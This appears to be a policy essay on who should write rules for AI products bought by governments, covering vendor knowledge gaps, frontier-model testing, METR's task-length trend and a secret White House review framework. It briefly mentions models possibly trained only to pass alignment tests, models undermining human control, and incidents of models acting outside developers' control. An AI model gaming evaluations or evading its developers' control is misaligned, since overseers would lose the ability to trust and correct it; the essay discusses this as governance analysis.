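A vendor's safeguards can also have gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against helping with biological weapons didn't run on those chats for eleven months, ending in April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself. Any rule that assumed the filters were always on would have been wrong about those chats.

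Smaller vendors may know even less. The study of the GovAI Coalition's fact sheets found that some build on another company's model and can't describe its training data.

Some of the missing knowledge doesn't exist anywhere yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but their training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If she is right, a vendor helping to write the rules can offer only an informed opinion about this risk.

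### Government tests and the companies' permission

Governments have begun to test frontier models themselves, mostly with the developers' consent.

| Who examines | What they can examine | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, under agreements announced in May 2026 | The companies, which signed the agreements |
| US National Security Agency and other officials, under an order of June 2026 | The most capable models, before release, using classified tests | The developer, which decides whether to take part |
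| UK AI Security Institute | At least one recent model, Claude Mythos 5, including its behaviour in cybersecurity tests | The developer, because Britain set up the institute without a legal power to demand models |

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the Commerce Department's agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. A month later, President Trump signed an executive order that set up classified tests and a review period before release, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The order asks developers to provide their most powerful models 30 days before release. It expressly disclaims any authority to license models or require advance clearance, notes the law firm Alston & Bird.

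Refusing may still be difficult. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that leading developers will have little commercial choice if agencies come to expect participation from companies that want federal contracts. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only".

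An education ministry would learn little from these tests. They check for dangers such as hacking, and a model could pass all of them and still explain fractions badly. The ministry has to test that itself, on the product its schools use.

It is also uncertain whether the knowledge gap between vendors and governments is widening. Companies use models internally that the public has never seen, and those models help build the next ones, so outsiders who watch only public releases fall further behind as models become more capable. But companies and legislators decide how much outsiders may see, and outsiders had much better access in 2026 than before. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and by autumn METR was reading one company's internal metrics on how it trains its models.

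### How a product outgrows its rules

In November 2026 METR reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 3.3 times during a 12-month agreement, which is about a tenfold increase. If models could handle one-hour tasks when the parties signed, they could handle ten-hour tasks by the end.

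| Arrangement | Length | Doublings | Rise in task length if the trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | 12 months | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| xAI's planned rollout in El Salvador | 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 times |
| Rwanda's memorandum with Anthropic | 36 months | 10 | About 1,000 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last three years, so the lower rows are illustrations, not forecasts. The result also depends on the doubling time. If that were six months, the rise over one year would be fourfold.

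The measure mostly covers software tasks. An earlier METR update also included a programming example, a test in which agents rebuild complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take people weeks (METR (2026)). A model that can program for ten hours is not ten times better at marking essays or noticing that two drugs interact. Some tasks, such as renewing a prescription, take a few minutes however capable the AI becomes.

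Human checks become harder to carry out as AI systems take on longer tasks. Suppose a city council requires an officer to read everything its AI assistant produces before anyone uses it. At first the assistant writes short formulas for a spreadsheet of housing payments, and the officer can follow each one. A year later it builds the whole payment system in one go, a job that would have taken a programmer more than a working day. The officer can either spend many hours reading it or approve it half-read, so the same rule now protects tenants much less.

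An update can also add functions that the rule doesn't cover. A ministry that allows a chatbot to "suggest marks" has not decided whether the chatbot may enter them in the school's records and email the parents. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, so a review on a fixed date each year could come too late.

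Two models that can do the same job may do it differently. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several companies' models the same instructions for judging how far each policy document dealt with national security, safety, civil and human rights, competition and economic resilience. They used 91 model policies, then checked the pattern on another 883 documents.

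One of the texts was a Biden-era rule on which countries could get the most powerful American AI. When asked only what the policy was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all described it as a national security policy. When given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified the rule's cybersecurity safeguards and audits, while Grok still described it mainly as an export control. Across the study, Grok put over 80% of the weight on a single theme in more than a third of cases. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to identify several aims in a policy. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, behaved more like Grok.

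The study doesn't establish why the models differ, and spotting more themes doesn't always make an analysis better. Carvão and colleagues also warn that an update can change how a vendor's model interprets a text, though they compared models from different vendors, not successive versions of the same model. They advise agencies to record the model and version they used, how they prompted it and how they checked the result.

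Officials now use AI products to help write the rules that govern them. If a ministry asks a chatbot to summarise 2,000 comments on its draft AI guidance, the summary may omit the ones about children's rights. The vendor would then have influenced the rule unintentionally and without attending any meetings.

### The White House's unpublished framework

Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that in August 2026 the White House discussed safety measures with AI companies and kept the measures secret. The measures were the framework for the voluntary reviews under the June order, and they cover testing models before release. They are not usage rules, but they affect what the government will know when it writes usage rules.

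The meeting took place on 4 August, after several incidents in which advanced models had apparently acted outside their developers' control. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies present, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Forlini (2026) wrote that they reviewed the "current draft", but a Fortune (2026) story from the same day described the framework as finished. Depending on whether officials could still change it, the companies were either commenting on a draft or only hearing the result, and neither amounts to co-writing. No public record shows that a company drafted any of the framework.

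Five Democratic senators, named in the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026), had written to the administration the day before. They objected to unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. One of them, Kirsten Gillibrand, wanted "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates". In the letter, published by Gillibrand's office (2026), the senators asked for a public framework in law and an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

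Officials had briefed only a handful of firms, and industry figures worried that companies that missed the meeting might stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them (Semafor, *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the preview had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework's text. They warned in their letter (ARI, 2026) that sharing it only with the largest companies may "enable regulatory capture".

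Secrecy makes sense for the tests themselves, because developers could train their models to pass published questions and a detailed list of hacking tests might help attackers. A Semafor columnist defended secrecy on the grounds that the government had little to hide yet, since it was still working out how to evaluate these models. The columnist conceded that nobody would accept secret methods for approving medicines or secret tests for car safety.

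Neither point justifies hiding the procedure. The government could publish which models it reviews, how long a review takes, who decides and what follows a bad result, without revealing any test questions. The senators' offer of a classified annex already allows the procedure to be public while the questions stay secret.

The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy then produced 132 pages of records, which revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). In October two Democratic senators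 asked how much the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*), a question nobody outside the talks can answer from the public record.

### Information without authorship

Even if only the vendor understood its product and everyone else fell further behind each month, it wouldn't follow that the vendor should write the rules. Tax authorities rely on companies' accounts, and drug regulators rely on trials that manufacturers run. The law requires companies to supply this information and punishes false statements, but it doesn't let them write the tax code.

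A wide gap between what the vendor knows and what officials can check is a reason to keep the vendor from drafting the rules. Suppose a company proposes this rule for marking: "A teacher must review the mark if the assistant's confidence is below 80%." An official who can't test how the assistant's confidence relates to its mistakes doesn't know whether this careful-sounding rule would catch most of the wrong marks or hardly any. Such a clause gets through more easily when officials can check less.

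There is good reason to show vendors a draft early and talk it through with their engineers, because some knowledge is hard to hand over. Officials may not know what to ask, and an engineer may not realise that a fact matters until she sees the draft. An official might think a phrase about refusal rates, like the disputed one in the Pentagon's contract papers, only concerns convenience until someone explains which safeguards it would remove. Defenders of co-writing can cite this difficulty in its favour, but vendors can give the same help by commenting on a draft that officials write.

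Speed is a better argument for letting the vendor decide some things alone, because a company can restrict a faulty model long before ministry officials could meet. A government could let the vendor tighten a limit at once but require official consent to loosen one. Tightening can also do harm, for instance if a chatbot suddenly refuses to discuss suicide with a class reading *Romeo and Juliet*. The vendor should therefore have to report each change, and the ministry should be able to ask the vendor to reverse it.

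A company's superior knowledge of its product also stops helping when the rules become political. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked bill on AI regulation that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz found the bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act. He also found it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic knows more about its models than any legislator does, but that gives it no special insight into whether Congress or the states should regulate them.

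### Three responses and their costs

| Response | What the government gains | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| A legal right of access for independent evaluators | Evidence that the vendor can't withhold | Possible leaks, too few qualified people, a slow start |
| Rules that lapse when the model changes | A new decision before schools or clinics rely on a new version | Interruptions, repeated testing, pressure to renew without looking |
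| Public technical staff | People who can test a product and rewrite a vendor's draft | High salaries, and staff who leave for the vendors |

With a legal right of access, evaluators would no longer need the vendor's consent, and the vendor could not veto their findings. A regulator could see the full evidence even if the public got a shortened version. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read what METR could not publish. Unlike a statute, which would apply every time, a subpoena would cover only one company on one occasion.

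Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals would become more serious, since more people would hold the secrets. Evaluators are scarce, and METR spent eleven weeks gathering evidence at a single company. If Cotra is right about the lack of settled methods, a hasty law might require certificates that mean very little. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, but state laws may not be enough either, because a federal discussion draft from June would temporarily override some of those on AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

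Under rules that lapse, an approval would cover one version of a product and end when the vendor replaced that version, unless officials renewed it after new tests. If a vendor released three major versions a year and each review took six weeks, the ministry would spend 18 weeks a year on reviews. During those weeks, schools would have to use the old version, which the vendor would have to keep running, or manage without the product.

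Small repairs should not trigger a review, so somebody other than the vendor has to decide what counts as a major change. A new power to act, such as sending messages or altering records, and a clear drop in the ministry's own test scores would both be sensible triggers. The bigger danger is that once thousands of lessons depend on the product, an official may sign the renewal as a matter of routine because nobody wants to cancel the lessons.

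Employing technical staff in government would make the other two responses work better, because someone has to understand the evaluators' evidence and run the tests before a renewal. Britain's institute found an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because it employed people who could run difficult tests. These people are expensive, and those who leave for a vendor take their knowledge of the government's tests with them. Small countries could share a team, though it would know less about each country's schools.

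Staff also need access, because nobody can inspect a company's training data from outside. But they can learn a good deal by testing the released product. For example, one engineer with an ordinary school account and the ministry's own test questions could tell a minister within three days of an update whether it had changed the answers.
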